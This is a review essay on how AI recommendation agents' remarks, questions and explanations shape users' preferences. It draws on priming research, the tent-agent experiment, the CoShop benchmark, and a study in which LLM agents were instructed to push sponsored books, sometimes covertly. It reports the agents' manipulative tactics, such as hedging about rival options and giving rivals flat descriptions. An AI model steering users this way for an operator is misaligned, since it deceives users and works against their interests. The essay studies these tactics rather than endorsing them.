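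Mac Giolla and colleagues counted only close replications, in which researchers try to repeat an earlier experiment as exactly as possible. They found 70 such replications of 49 results. Of the 18 that involved an author of the original study, 12 succeeded, and the average effect was 0.40 standard deviations. None of the 52 by independent teams succeeded, and their average effect was 0.002, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.03.

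Defenders of social priming attribute such failures to the effects being sensitive to details of the setting that nobody fully understands. On this view, the original researchers might succeed more often because they know how to run the experiment. Mac Giolla and colleagues, following the psychologist Daniel Simons, reply that other people can learn very little from an effect only its discoverers can produce. This reply is even stronger when applied to AI agents, because an operator who wants to influence thousands of renters needs a cue that works in ordinary conversations, and an effect that disappears in another laboratory is unlikely to work there.

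The failures extend to judgements of other people. Srull and Wyer (1979) had participants unscramble sentences, many of them about hostile acts, and then read about a man whose behaviour was ambiguous. Participants who had seen more hostile sentences judged him more hostile. Many laboratories later repeated the experiment, and *Registered Replication Report on Srull and Wyer* (McCarthy and colleagues, 2018) found that the hostile sentences raised ratings of the man's hostility by 0.08 scale points. They also lowered hostility ratings of his behaviours by 0.08 points, the opposite of what the theory predicts. McCarthy and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't produce an effect large enough to detect routinely. Making a concept accessible is therefore much easier than getting it to influence a later judgement.

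### Backgrounds, layouts and the weight of an attribute

Mandel and Johnson, in *When Web Pages Influence Choice* (2002), tested whether a cue could change how much weight people give a product attribute. They asked people to choose between two sofas in an online shop, one cheaper and the other more comfortable. Some people first saw a welcome page with a background of clouds, meant to suggest comfort. Others saw the same text on a green background with pennies, meant to suggest money. Bellman, Johnson and colleagues (2004), in *Designing Marketplaces of the Artificial*, describe a similar test in which a background of flames made safety more important to shoppers.

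Human Factors International's *What was that I saw?*, a newsletter for web designers, reports the sofa results. Among people who saw the clouds, 39.5 per cent chose the cheaper sofa, compared with 49 per cent of those who saw the pennies. The clouds group spent about 14 seconds reading about comfort and 7 about price, while the pennies group spent 11.4 seconds on comfort and 14.5 on price.

A third group saw neither background, and 49 per cent of them chose the cheaper sofa too. On these figures, the pennies had no effect, and the whole difference came from the clouds. One possible explanation is that shoppers already have price in mind, so a reminder adds little. If so, an agent would also gain little by reminding a renter about the rent, and more by raising an attribute the renter hadn't been thinking about.

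Mandel and Johnson found that the backgrounds led novices to look up different information, which changed what they chose. The backgrounds also changed experts' choices, but not what they looked up. So part of the effect on novices came from reading more about comfort. That is new information about the sofas, not priming in the narrow sense. An agent's remark could work the same way. A renter who hears about air quality may ask three more questions about it and none about the commute, and then choose based on the answers.

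In the chapter version of *When Web Pages Influence Choice*, Mandel and Johnson add that most of their respondents, both novices and experts, said a web page's background would not affect them. People who believe this have no reason to correct for the background's influence.

Mandel and Johnson's experiment is the closest thing in the priming literature to a direct test of attribute weight. FORRT's *Journal of Consumer Research*, the atlas's list for the journal that published the study, covers 38 findings that other researchers have tried to replicate or reproduce, and this one is not among them. Of the 38, the atlas records 24 as failed, 7 as mixed and 7 as successful. Researchers may choose to replicate the findings they most doubt, so the journal's other results may be sounder than this suggests. But the list gives little reason to trust an untested result from 2002, particularly one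 that relies on a subtle background image.

Other experiments changed how much weight people gave an attribute by changing how it was displayed. Weingarten and Hutchinson asked people how much they would pay for 16 versions of a product, such as a car described by its fuel economy, sound system, safety rating and warranty. In the first eight judgements, people saw two versions at a time. For some people, the two versions differed in only one attribute, which always came last in the description, so that it stood out. The more an attribute stood out, the more it added to the price people were willing to pay. Attributes at the top or bottom of a description also counted for more than those in the middle. Everyone could see all four attributes throughout, so no one had to recall anything they had forgotten. This is a working paper, but its set-up resembles an agent's list of flats much more closely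 than a cloudy background does. It suggests that an agent could influence a renter's choice by showing pairs of flats that differ mainly in air quality.

A shop can also make an attribute matter more to shoppers by making products easier to compare on it. Bellman and colleagues cite experiments by Lohse and Johnson (1998) in which shoppers who could sort products by an attribute, such as the fat content of cereal, gave that attribute more importance. In *Agents to the Rescue?*, West, Ariely and colleagues (1999) imagine a retailer that allows sorting only on attributes where its own products do well. They warn that consumers could be worse off if sellers design their sites to bias choices, although competition might drive out sellers that sell people things against their interests.

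The same technique can help buyers. West and colleagues describe an online wine shop that Lynch and Ariely built in 1998 to vary how easily shoppers could process information about price and about quality. When quality was easy to judge, shoppers gave more weight to it and less to price. They later drank the wines at home and were happier with the ones they had bought when quality information was easy to use. An agent that clearly compares the air quality of different homes may likewise help a renter who would otherwise have overlooked it.

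### Television news and the issues that count

Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder carried out the leading experiments on issue priming, which they collected in *News That Matters* (1987). In early experiments with Mark Peters, they paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, to watch the evening news over several days, having secretly edited the broadcasts to add stories about one national problem. Viewers who saw added stories about weaknesses in American defence ranked defence sixth out of eight national problems beforehand and second afterwards.

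A change in that ranking shows only that viewers thought the problem more important. To find out whether viewers also judged the president by it, the researchers asked them to rate his performance on each problem and overall. The defence rating predicted the overall rating more closely among viewers who had seen the defence stories than among other viewers. The researchers concluded that the news had given defence more weight. Viewers could easily see and understand the stories, so these experiments are closer to an agent's remark than word-puzzle experiments are.

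However, a closer match between people's views on an issue and their votes does not necessarily mean that they gave the issue more weight. Gabriel Lenz (2009) explored another explanation in *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming*. Suppose a voter already supports a candidate and has no firm view on public pensions. During the campaign she learns the candidate's position on pensions and adopts it. Her view on pensions now matches her vote, so a survey taken after the campaign will make it look as though pensions had become important to her choice, even though she chose the candidate before she adopted that view.

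Lenz tested this by reanalysing four cases of supposed issue priming with panel surveys, which interview the same people several times and so record the views they held before an issue became prominent. He found little evidence that those earlier views had more influence afterwards. Instead, many people learned where their preferred party or candidate stood and then adopted the same position.

His result does not overturn the New Haven experiments. Iyengar and Kinder controlled which stories people saw and asked mostly how well the president had performed, whereas Lenz studied real campaigns and people's positions on policy. A president's performance on defence is not a policy position that viewers can adopt. But the same weakness affects studies of AI agents. A renter who likes flat B for its balcony may hear about the incinerator and then treat clean air as a respectable reason to take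 B. If researchers ask only afterwards how much air quality matters, it will seem that the agent primed the renter. They need to ask before the agent speaks, though this is awkward because asking also raises the attribute.

### Easy to recall, or taken to be important

Iyengar and Kinder attributed their results to accessibility. People can't consider everything they know about a president, so they rely on whatever comes to mind most easily, and recent news makes some things easier to recall. On this account viewers are fairly passive, and a story about defence would affect them the same way whether or not they thought the editors had good reasons to run it.

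Joanne Miller and Jon Krosnick (2000) questioned this in *News Media Impact on the Ingredients of Presidential Evaluations*. In two experiments they exposed people to news on an issue and measured both how accessible the issue became and how much weight people gave it when judging the president. The news did make the issue more accessible, but this did not explain the change in weight, which appeared mainly among people who knew a good deal about politics and trusted the news media. Miller and Krosnick concluded that these people inferred from the coverage that the issue mattered to the country, and so gave it more weight.

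Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley (1997) reached a similar result with a different kind of news story in *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance*. They showed people one of two local television reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally in Ohio. One treated the rally as a question of free speech, the other as a threat to public order. Those who saw the free-speech report were more willing to let the Klan hold rallies. The reports changed how important public order seemed to viewers, but not how easily ideas about free speech or public order came to mind. A second experiment, with a simulated electronic news service, produced the same pattern.

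In the flat example, the renter may give pollution more weight because they are now thinking about it, or because they assume that a knowledgeable agent would only mention it for a reason. In Franke and de Jager's example, Bob makes the same kind of inference about the eggs.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. If the renter is relying on an inference, the remark should have less effect once they learn that the agent earns a commission on flat B, and almost none if they believe that the agent chooses its topics at random. If accessibility alone explains the effect, neither should matter much unless it prompts the renter to correct for the remark's influence. The inference account also predicts that well-informed users who trust the agent will be easier to influence than suspicious ones. That would be a problem even for honest operators, because users need to trust the agent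 to benefit from its good advice, and that trust would also make them more susceptible to slanted remarks.

Some evidence still supports accessibility. Mandel and Johnson's result, if it holds, is hard to explain by inference, because people who see clouds behind the text of a shop's welcome page are unlikely to reason that the shop considers comfort important. In Weingarten and Hutchinson's experiment, people may have valued an attribute more because they kept looking at it, or because they assumed that the researchers had varied it for a reason. Their theory allows for both, since it treats ease of recall as one of the things that make a consideration seem relevant. Miller and Krosnick's finding is still the better guide to an agent in conversation, because they studied a source that openly chose what to talk about.

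### The focusing illusion

David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman found that people can give an attribute too much weight even when no one has recommended it. In *Does Living in California Make People Happy?* (1998), they surveyed nearly 2,000 students in the American Midwest and Southern California. Some rated their own satisfaction with life, and others estimated that of a student like themselves in one of the two regions. Students in the two regions were equally satisfied, but in both regions, those estimating someone else's satisfaction expected Californians to be happier.

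The main reason was the climate, which students thought would matter more to someone in the other region than to someone in their own. When they compared the regions, they thought about the weather because it is one of the most obvious differences. People who live in California spend most of their day thinking about classes, friends and money. Schkade and Kahneman called this a focusing illusion, in which an attribute seems to matter more while people are thinking about it than it will in practice.

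A renter choosing between two flats is in much the same position as the students who compared regions. With the incinerator in mind, they may imagine worrying about the air every day in flat A. If they take flat B, they will soon stop noticing the clean air but will still have the longer commute. The agent can cause this mistake with a single true sentence, and so can an accurate table that lists the two distances side by side.

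The focusing illusion can also affect how the renter weighs attributes they raised themselves. Someone who has spent a week comparing rents may overestimate how much a slightly higher rent would bother them, and the agent's remark about air might correct this. Schkade and Kahneman studied satisfaction, which depends partly on what people notice, but air pollution can harm a person's lungs whether or not they think about it. A renter may correctly predict that they would get used to the incinerator but still misjudge its effect on their health. Evidence of a focusing illusion therefore doesn't show that the renter gave pollution the right weight before the agent mentioned it.

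### Cues delivered by an artificial agent

Few researchers have had an artificial agent deliver a prime of the classic kind. In *Subliminal Priming in Human-Agent Interaction*, Sanoubari, Geiskkovitch and colleagues (2018) tried this in two exploratory studies, one in a laboratory and one online. They inserted single-frame images, too brief for viewers to notice consciously, into an agent's video feed. The images may have changed how people saw the agent and how much they enjoyed the task, but the researchers found no effect on people's mood or on how persuasive the agent was. Two exploratory studies can't rule out a small effect, though the null result is what one would expect from the independent replications of behavioural priming.

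Genç, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion in Pixels and Prose*, recruited 344 people online to talk with a conversational agent that asked for donations to an animal charity. Before the conversation, one group saw a happy picture made with AI, another saw a distressing one and the rest saw none. The agent then spoke either optimistically or pessimistically. Afterwards, participants decided how much to give in a fictional donation.

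The people who saw no picture gave the most and felt more empathy in the situation, although earlier research had suggested that distressing pictures would increase donations. The optimistic agent earned more trust than the pessimistic one but did not raise more money, and no combination of picture and tone changed donations. Genç and colleagues suggest that people may have somehow compensated for the pictures. If so, this would be an example of the correction step, but the experiment wasn't designed to show it.

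Neither experiment tested the effect of mentioning an attribute the user had not raised. A picture of a sad dog may affect how someone feels, but it doesn't give them a new feature on which to compare charities. If the agent had said that one charity spends far more of its income on administration than another, that would have been closer to the remark about flat A. Both results are evidence against the idea that an agent can steer people with well-chosen images or moods, but they are little evidence about the effect of an agent naming a relevant difference.

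### What an agent's remark resembles

When an agent says that flat A is near an incinerator, it is doing something close to what the New Haven broadcasts did. In both cases, a visible source chooses a subject that the audience recognises and that bears on the judgement they are about to make. The remark may lead the user to give more weight to one attribute of a product, which is the effect Mandel and Johnson looked for. It has little in common with the old-age words, which had no bearing on how fast people should walk and were supposed to work only if people missed the connection.

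The failures of behavioural priming therefore don't show that the remark would be ineffective. They do count against a more alarming possibility, in which an agent slips words such as "fresh" and "breathe" into small talk so that the user will later choose the flat with cleaner air. None of the 52 independent replications could reproduce that kind of effect. The multi-laboratory test of Srull and Wyer's experiment casts doubt on a slightly different tactic, in which an agent talks about pollution in general so that the user will read something sinister into the phrase "lively industrial area". Bringing pollution to mind may not be enough to change how the user interprets the phrase.

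Attribute priming is more relevant because it would explain how an agent could shift a user's preferences just by repeating a distance they already know, but it is less well established. The evidence for it is an unreplicated experiment on backgrounds, a working paper on product descriptions and some studies of how shops display information. Miller and Krosnick's results suggest that users also give an attribute more weight when they trust that the agent had a good reason to bring it up.

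A renter who learns about the incinerator for the first time has a new fact and a new attribute to consider, and could sensibly change their mind without any priming. The failed replications of priming studies don't bear on this case. Such learning may account for most of an agent's power over a user's choice, in which case the effect would be larger and more reliable than the record of priming research suggests. Häubl and Murray varied which attributes a recommendation agent used to compare products for shoppers, which is closer to this case than the studies of walking speed or wallpaper are.

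## How an agent's questions and explanations form preferences

A recommendation agent is software that asks about a user's preferences and then suggests or ranks options accordingly. It can rarely ask about every attribute, so someone has to choose which ones it covers. In an experiment published in 2003, Gerald Häubl and Kyle Murray found that this choice can change what people buy. More recently, researchers at Stanford modeled how an agent's questions and explanations can also help users who don't yet know what to look for.

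### The tent experiment

In a laboratory study described in a chapter of *Online Consumer Psychology* (Haugtvedt, Machleit and Yalch, 2005), Häubl and Murray had people shop for a backpacking tent in an online store. Every shopper used a recommendation agent, which asked one group how important a tent's weight and warranty were to them and asked the other group about durability and the fabric of the outer sheet. The agent then ranked the tents by how well they suited the shopper's answers. It changed only the order of the list, and shoppers could still look at every tent in the store.

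Some shoppers faced a trade-off, because the lighter tents in their store were less durable. The vast majority of them chose a tent that was better on the attributes the agent had asked about, tending to buy a light tent if it had asked about weight and a durable one if it had asked about durability. Bellman and colleagues note that shoppers relied on these attributes even when the attributes would ordinarily seem trivial.

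For other shoppers, the lighter tents were also the more durable ones, and the agent's questions had no effect on what they chose. A tent that is both the lightest and the most durable remains the best choice however a shopper weighs the two attributes, just as flat A did when it was better on both rent and commute.

After the shopping trip, Häubl and Murray removed the agent and asked people to choose between pairs of tents. Those whose preferences the agent had affected still preferred the attributes it had included 48 per cent more than those it had left out. Some of these people may have wanted a light tent all along, so the figure could overstate how much of the agent's influence lasted.

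The agent both asked about weight and sorted the tents by it, so the purchases can't show that asking alone would have been enough to influence what people bought. The later choices are better evidence of the question's effect because they involved no sorted list, although people had used one earlier. Everyone shopped with an agent, so the experiment doesn't show what people would have chosen unprompted. A question about weight may have distracted a camper who needed a tough tent, or helped one who had forgotten how far they would have to carry it.

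### Why the questions worked

One possible explanation is priming. A question about weight makes the shopper think about weight, and the shopper then gives it more importance without noticing why. Murray and Häubl would expect this effect to fade after the shopping trip, unless the shopper had thought about the attribute enough to form a lasting view. For example, a camper who spends a minute imagining carrying a heavy rucksack may still want a light tent after forgetting the question.

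The layout of the list could also have produced the effect, because sorting tents by weight makes their weights easier to compare. Murray and Häubl cite a 1977 study by Russo, which suggests that listing products in order of unit price makes shoppers give unit price more importance. This effect of layout isn't priming in the narrow sense, since a shopper could have every attribute in mind and still use the one that is easiest to compare.

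Finally, shoppers may infer from the agent's questions what they ought to care about. This differs from priming because it depends on the agent's apparent expertise. People generally expect what others say to be relevant, and they may expect the same of an agent. A shop knows a lot about what its customers want, so if its agent asks about the warranty, the warranty probably matters to most people who buy tents. A shopper without firm preferences could sensibly use that as a guide.

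Murray and Häubl favour this last explanation because the effect disappeared in the store without trade-offs. They argue that shoppers there would quickly realise that any attribute could lead them to a good tent, and that priming and layout can't explain the difference between the stores. But if the lightest tent is also the most durable, a shopper will buy it however important they consider each attribute, so priming could have doubled the importance of lightness without changing what anyone bought.

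The later choices between pairs of tents support the inference account better, since priming should have faded by then and there was no list to follow. But someone who has just chosen a light tent may also keep choosing light ones because of that first choice. Murray and Häubl cite research by Muthukrishnan and Kardes (2001) in which people formed a tentative theory, based on their first choice, about which attribute made the product good and carried it into later choices.

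Häubl and Murray also varied one sentence in the instructions, which explained why the agent asked about those particular attributes:

| Reason given for the attributes | Average time spent searching | Average number of tents examined |
|---|---|---|
| They were important to other consumers | 62.7 seconds | 7.75 |
| The choice was random | 81.9 seconds | 9.00 |
| They were unimportant to other consumers but deserved some attention | 83.6 seconds | 9.64 |

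Shoppers who were given a good reason for the questions searched less, presumably because they trusted the list more, which fits the inference account. Those told that the attributes were chosen at random searched about as much as those told that the attributes were unimportant, so the good reason seems to have reassured people more than the bad one worried them. The chapter does not report how the stated reason affected purchases, which would be a better test. If shoppers who knew that the attributes were random still bought tents that were better on them, priming or layout would be the more likely cause.

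### What related experiments found

There seems to be no published direct replication of the tent experiment. Some other priming findings have replicated poorly, so its result warrants more caution than its frequent citation might suggest. Researchers have, however, studied several related effects.

The tent experiment left open whether an agent's questions can make people worse off. *When Electronic Recommendation Agents Backfire*, a working paper by Lajos, Chattopadhyay and Sengupta (2008), addresses this question. Its data suggest that people who use an agent that asks about attributes give too much weight to practical ones and too little to those that make a product enjoyable. Using the agent also lowered people's satisfaction with their choice over one to two weeks.

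An agent can cause this harm without being self-interested. Murray and Häubl observe that designers tend to include attributes that most products share and that can be expressed as numbers. Software for renters, for example, can ask about floor area and distance to the station more easily than about the pleasure of eating breakfast in a sunny kitchen. An honest agent may therefore leave that pleasure out, and the renter may end up giving it too little weight.

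An agent can also draw attention to an attribute by showing an option that has it. In *New Hidden Persuaders*, Köcher, Jugovac and colleagues (2019) found that a recommended product can act as an anchor, a starting point that influences how people judge the other products. According to TU Dortmund's press release on the study (2019), shoppers pay more attention to products that resemble the recommendation and choose them more often. If renters behave the same way, an agent that recommends one flat with very clean air could make other flats with clean air more attractive.

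In *Memory Priming and User Preferences*, Anagnostopoulou, Bothos and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of a question on its own. They had 80 people rate three films and asked them about their favourite genres either before or after. Those who answered the question afterwards tended to give lower ratings, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In a companion experiment, 60 people read a short text before rating films. Those who read a story about aliens rated a science-fiction film significantly higher, but the evidence for a similar effect on a documentary was weaker.

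Both experiments were small, and the researchers excluded people who said they disliked the genres. In the story experiment, people stated their tastes only after reading the story and rating it, so the story could have affected who stayed in the sample. A better test of whether questions alone can shape preferences would have an agent ask different people different questions and then show everyone the same unsorted list.

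### Why an agent leaves attributes out

Even an honest agent has to choose which attributes to ask about. Murray and Häubl point out that many products have so many attributes that learning a person's preferences on all of them would take a great deal of data or conversation. But an operator may also omit an attribute to make it seem less important. For example, a seller whose tents are light but fragile would want an agent that never asks about durability.

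MIT Sloan Management Review's *Double Agents* distinguishes aids that only help buyers from those that also steer them. It puts a Canadian website that screened houses by price, location, size and other attributes in the first group, and a General Motors tool that recommended cars in the second. A buyer may see a similar short questionnaire on both sites, so an agent's selectivity doesn't show whose interests it serves.

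People still have good reasons to use such agents. Murray and Häubl cite Häubl and Trifts (2000), in which shoppers with a recommendation agent made better decisions with less effort. Murray and Häubl also suspect that people overestimate their ability to correct for a biased adviser. A renter may know that a letting agent's software favours certain flats and rely on it anyway, confident that they can correct for the bias.

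### Helping a user who cannot answer yet

The tent shoppers could say how much a tent's weight mattered to them, but someone buying their first hiking boots may not know that boots come in different widths, or that tread depth affects where they can walk safely. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that an agent should bring up such attributes before not knowing about them leads the user to a bad purchase. It proposes a model called CoPref, short for "co-constructed preferences", of how an agent could do this.

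In CoPref, the user has a target item, x*, and for any attribute f they prefer the value that the target has, φ_f(x*). If the target is a wide boot, they prefer wide boots. But at any turn t, the user has formed preferences about only some attributes, and these attributes make up their preference state, Sₜ. The state starts small and grows as the agent helps the user learn about more attributes. At the end, the user judges the recommended items only on the attributes in that state.

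The agent's task depends on the kind of attribute. Saracay and colleagues borrow the distinction between search, experience and credence attributes from economics, but call the attributes "features". The examples below apply this distinction to a renter.

| Kind of attribute | What the user needs | What the agent can do | Example for a renter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | A prompt | Ask a question, show examples or explain | Monthly rent |
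| Experience | Real options to react to | Show examples | An open or separate kitchen |
| Credence | Background knowledge | Explain | Exposure to fine particles |

A renter who has never heard of fine particles can't usefully say how much exposure they would accept until the agent explains what the particles are and how they affect health. The renter would then depend on the agent for both the idea that the particles matter and much of the evidence for it. An explanation can therefore help more than a question, but the user will also find it harder to tell if the explanation is slanted.

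CoPref models whether a user is aware of an attribute but has no separate measure of how much weight the user gives it. In the model, a question can add an attribute to the user's preference state but can't make it count for more than it should, so the model can't represent the effect Häubl and Murray found. Saracay and colleagues also assume that a single message is enough for the user to form a preference, and that the user never forgets or revises it, though they acknowledge that real preferences may be less stable.

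### Did examples and explanations help real people?

To test the model, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. Only 28 per cent said they were very familiar with sweaters. Each person went through ten attributes, such as price, neckline and material. For each one, they could either answer a question about what they wanted or ask for examples or an explanation. If they asked for help, the researchers gave it and then repeated the question.

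Everyone asked for help with at least one attribute. People went on to state a preference 85 per cent of the time after requesting examples and 75 per cent of the time after requesting an explanation. These figures count each person's response to each attribute separately, so they are not percentages of people.

People also needed different kinds of help. About 44 per cent asked for examples on some attributes and explanations on others, while the rest asked for only one kind of help. Requests for explanations clustered around a few technical attributes, including shoulder style, but no attribute except gender fell into the same category for everyone. An agent therefore can't rely on a fixed list of attributes to explain, because users may differ in what they already know.

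The results are encouraging, but Saracay and colleagues counted a preference as "unlocked" if the person wrote anything at all in answer to the second question. "The second one looks nice" would count, though the person may forget about it a minute later. The study also had no group that heard the question twice without getting any help, so some people might have answered the second time even without help.

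### How well agents did in CoShop

Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, a test in which agents help simulated shoppers find clothes, films or books. Each kind of product has 100 simulated users, based on records of real customers. The target is the last item the customer bought or rated at least four out of five stars. A language model plays each user but can draw only on preferences the user has formed so far.

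The agent talks to the user for up to five turns, searches the catalogue and writes a report recommending five items. The user then picks one. The agent succeeds only if the user picks the target item, so it has to find that item and help the user recognise it.

None of the five language models tested succeeded more than 56 per cent of the time for any kind of product when they had to help users form their preferences in conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 27.6 per cent in this setting, compared with 94.3 per cent when it had the user's full preferences from the start. Part of this gap comes from having to learn the preferences at all. A comparison using GPT-5.2 isolates the effect of users who can't answer every question. The model succeeded 57 per cent of the time when questions alone could bring out every preference, and 27.7 per cent when some attributes needed examples or explanations.

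The agents often missed chances to help users form preferences. None of the models regularly explained technical attributes unprompted, so users never formed preferences on the credence attributes. GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to confirm things users had already made clear. In 35 per cent of GPT-4.1 mini's conversations, the user asked for more detail about an item and the model repeated the attributes it had already given.

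When Saracay and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 mini's item descriptions with ones that mentioned every attribute in the catalogue, users had formed 61 per cent of their preferences by the end, up from 44 per cent, and the success rate rose from 36 to 46 per cent. In another test, users who were given complete descriptions of the recommended items and all of their own preferences picked the target more often than the agents had ranked it first. So an agent that teaches users about the options can help them make a better choice than it would have made for them.

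A simulated user doesn't get tired, however. The average item of clothing in CoShop has about 37 relevant attributes, and the average film has about 88. A real shopper would probably skim descriptions covering that many attributes, or give too much weight to whichever ones stood out. CoShop also works out which attributes the agent has mentioned by using a language model, which identified questions correctly only 74 per cent of the time. The scores are therefore better evidence that these agents explained too little than of how often they would fail real shoppers.

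### What if there is no target to uncover?

CoPref assumes that the target already contains the user's preferences and that the agent's task is to uncover them. CoShop takes a past purchase or rating as the target. But the tent experiment suggests that a purchase can depend on what an agent asked. Suppose someone built CoShop users from Häubl and Murray's shoppers. Their targets would mostly be light tents if they had answered questions about weight, and durable tents if they had answered questions about durability. A new agent that led them back to those tents would score highly for uncovering their preferences, even though an earlier agent's questions had helped form them.

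The assumption is more reasonable for some attributes than for others. A walker may have wide feet without knowing that boots come in different widths, so the agent has something to uncover. A child's asthma gives a parent a reason to avoid polluted air even before anyone mentions pollution. But there may be no such fact about which shoulder style someone wants on a sweater, or how much extra commuting a first-time renter would accept for cleaner air.

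Suppose this renter rates the two flats as before and weights rent and commute equally, but has no settled weight for pollution. One agent starts by explaining what fine particles do to the lungs. After thinking about it, the renter gives distance from pollution a weight of 0.3, and flat B wins by 69 to 58.5. If another agent had started with rent and commute, the same renter might have given pollution a weight of 0.1, and flat A would have won by 69.5 to 63. The renter could sincerely defend either choice, and neither agent would have misjudged an existing preference, because the renter had not yet decided how much pollution mattered.

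In that case, we can't use accuracy to judge which agent did better. We could instead check whether the renter would make the same choice if the agent raised the attributes in a different order. If so, the preference is at least robust to how the conversation went. We could also ask whether the renter is still happy with the flat some weeks later, much as Lajos and colleagues did with their participants. Both tests have limits, because people can get used to a flat that is bad for their health, and a preference can be genuine even if it depends on which explanation came first.

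When a user has no settled preference, the same explanation can serve either the user or the operator. In CoPref, the renter already wants a certain amount of clean air, so an explanation of fine particles can only help them find out how much. For a renter with no settled view, the explanation helps determine how much they will want. An agent trying to help would give it because the renter can't make an informed choice without it, and an agent earning a commission on flat B could give it because it makes flat B look better.

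Saracay and colleagues suggest training agents with CoPref users, which should make them better at teaching people to recognise an item that suits them, the skill that CoShop rewards. An operator could use the same skill to make a user feel that flat B is right for them. The operator's task would be easier, because a CoShop agent has to find out which item is the target, whereas the operator can name flat B in the agent's instructions.

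A single conversation may therefore not show which goal an agent serves, but the agent's behaviour with other flats could. If flat B were the one near the incinerator, a helpful agent would still explain fine particles, while an agent built to earn the commission would have no reason to mention them.

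## What experiments with persuasive AI agents show

Researchers have given language models a product to promote and found that talking to them can move many people towards choosing it. It is much less clear how the models do this, or how much of the effect comes from raising attributes the user has not mentioned.

### Choosing a book

Salvi and colleagues asked 2,012 regular eBook readers in the United States to choose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to an agent that ran on one of five leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each time the agent searched the catalogue, the software returned the five books closest to the reader's request and marked one of them at random as sponsored. Because the marking was random, the sponsored book was no better on average than the other four, and readers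 who ignored the promotion would have chosen it about 20 per cent of the time.

The experiment had five conditions, one with a search page and four with a chat agent. The search page listed sponsored books at the top. In one chat condition, the agent showed the sponsored book first but used the catalogue's descriptions. In the other three, the agent wrote its own descriptions, and the researchers instructed it to persuade readers to choose the sponsored book. In one of these three, readers got a warning that the agent would promote some books and saw a "Sponsored" label on them. In another, the researchers told the agent to persuade readers subtly enough that they wouldn't notice.

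| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Kept the book instead of $1 | Change in keeping after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 points |
| Persuasion with label and warning | 55.5% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 points |
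| Persuasion with hidden intent | 40.7% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 points |

Moving from search to chat did not by itself significantly change the share of readers who chose a sponsored book. Persuasion raised that share by 34 percentage points over the plain chat, so about a third of readers chose a sponsored book instead of the one they would otherwise have chosen. The resulting share ranged from 48 per cent with GPT-5.2 to 68 per cent with Claude Opus 4.5. With only about 80 readers per model, none of the differences between models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

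The label and warning lowered the share by 5.7 points, which was not significant either. But the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4, so the label may have had a useful effect that the experiment was too small to detect. Salvi and colleagues ran the labelled and hidden conditions in February and the other three in January, so participants were not randomly assigned to see a label.

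These readers were choosing among five books that all roughly fitted their request, and they weren't paying for the book. An agent would probably have more trouble swaying a renter who already rates flat A 15 points above flat B. But the sponsored books were chosen at random, and Salvi and colleagues expect that an advertiser who matched products to people could do even better.

### What readers noticed

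After the task, the researchers asked readers whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the agent or search page had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of the books a reader named that were sponsored, and readers who noticed no bias score zero. With open persuasion, only 22.3 per cent of readers reported bias, and most of the others had not suspected any. Those who reported bias were right about 80 per cent of the books they named.

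When the agent hid its intent, 14.6 per cent reported bias, which was not significantly different from the 11.7 per cent who reported it on the search page. The readers who named books on the search page did little better than chance.

Even among readers who had seen labels and a warning, only 39.9 per cent said they had noticed bias. The wording of the question may partly explain this, because someone who sees an openly labelled advertisement could reasonably answer that they noticed no bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that readers noticed the labels but didn't connect them to the agent's advice.

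### Keeping the book or taking a dollar

Each reader could then keep the chosen book or take a dollar instead. If the agent had pushed people into books they didn't want, more of them should have taken the dollar. The share who kept the book ranged from 30 to 39 per cent across conditions, and none of the differences was significant. Readers were also about equally confident in every condition that the book suited them. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the agents had genuinely convinced readers.

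That is plausible if readers had no ranking of the five books beforehand and formed one while reading about them. But more than 60 per cent of readers in every condition gave up the book for a dollar, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. Most of them evidently cared little about the choice, so the test could easily have failed to detect a loss. On average, the sponsored books also suited readers as well as the others did, so steering did them little harm. An agent that steers a renter to a worse flat could do more.

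The researchers then told readers which books were sponsored and let them decide again. In the open persuasion condition, 26 readers, about one in six of those who had kept their book, now gave it up, and five switched the other way. On the search page, about one in thirteen gave theirs up. Most readers stood by their choice, but a minority seem to have valued the book less once they knew how the agent had promoted it. Readers who had been warned from the start that the agent would promote some books reacted as strongly as the rest.

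### Caveats about the other books

Salvi and colleagues sorted the agents' tactics into eleven types, six that make a book sound better and five that make it sound worse. Three language models then labeled the tactics in the 1,207 conversations with persuading agents, and a tactic counted only if all three found it.

With open persuasion, the agents used superlatives or emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for the others. They linked sponsored books to the reader's own tastes 65 points more often. They added caveats or warnings to the other books 55 points more often, a tactic the researchers call active hedging. They also gave those books flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. Provably false praise was rare, with a difference of only 3 points.

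The researchers then looked at which tactics were associated with success. Hedging was the strongest predictor. Readers were 20.9 percentage points more likely to choose the sponsored book when the agent hedged about every rival book but never about the sponsored one than when it treated them all alike. The corresponding difference was 18.9 points for flat descriptions of rivals and 11.8 points for personalisation. Superlatives showed no association, probably because nearly every agent used them, which left too little variation to detect one.

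These are correlations, because the agents chose their tactics as each conversation went along. Something about a reader could have led the agent to hedge more and also made that reader easier to persuade. The ranking of the tactics is also uncertain, since the confidence intervals for hedging (10.9 to 31.0 points) and flat descriptions (7.7 to 30.0) largely overlap. When the researchers also accounted for features of the wording, such as the length of each description, the figure for hedging fell to 14.2 points and the figure for flat descriptions was higher, at 17.0. None of the tactics was then significant after correction for the number of tests.

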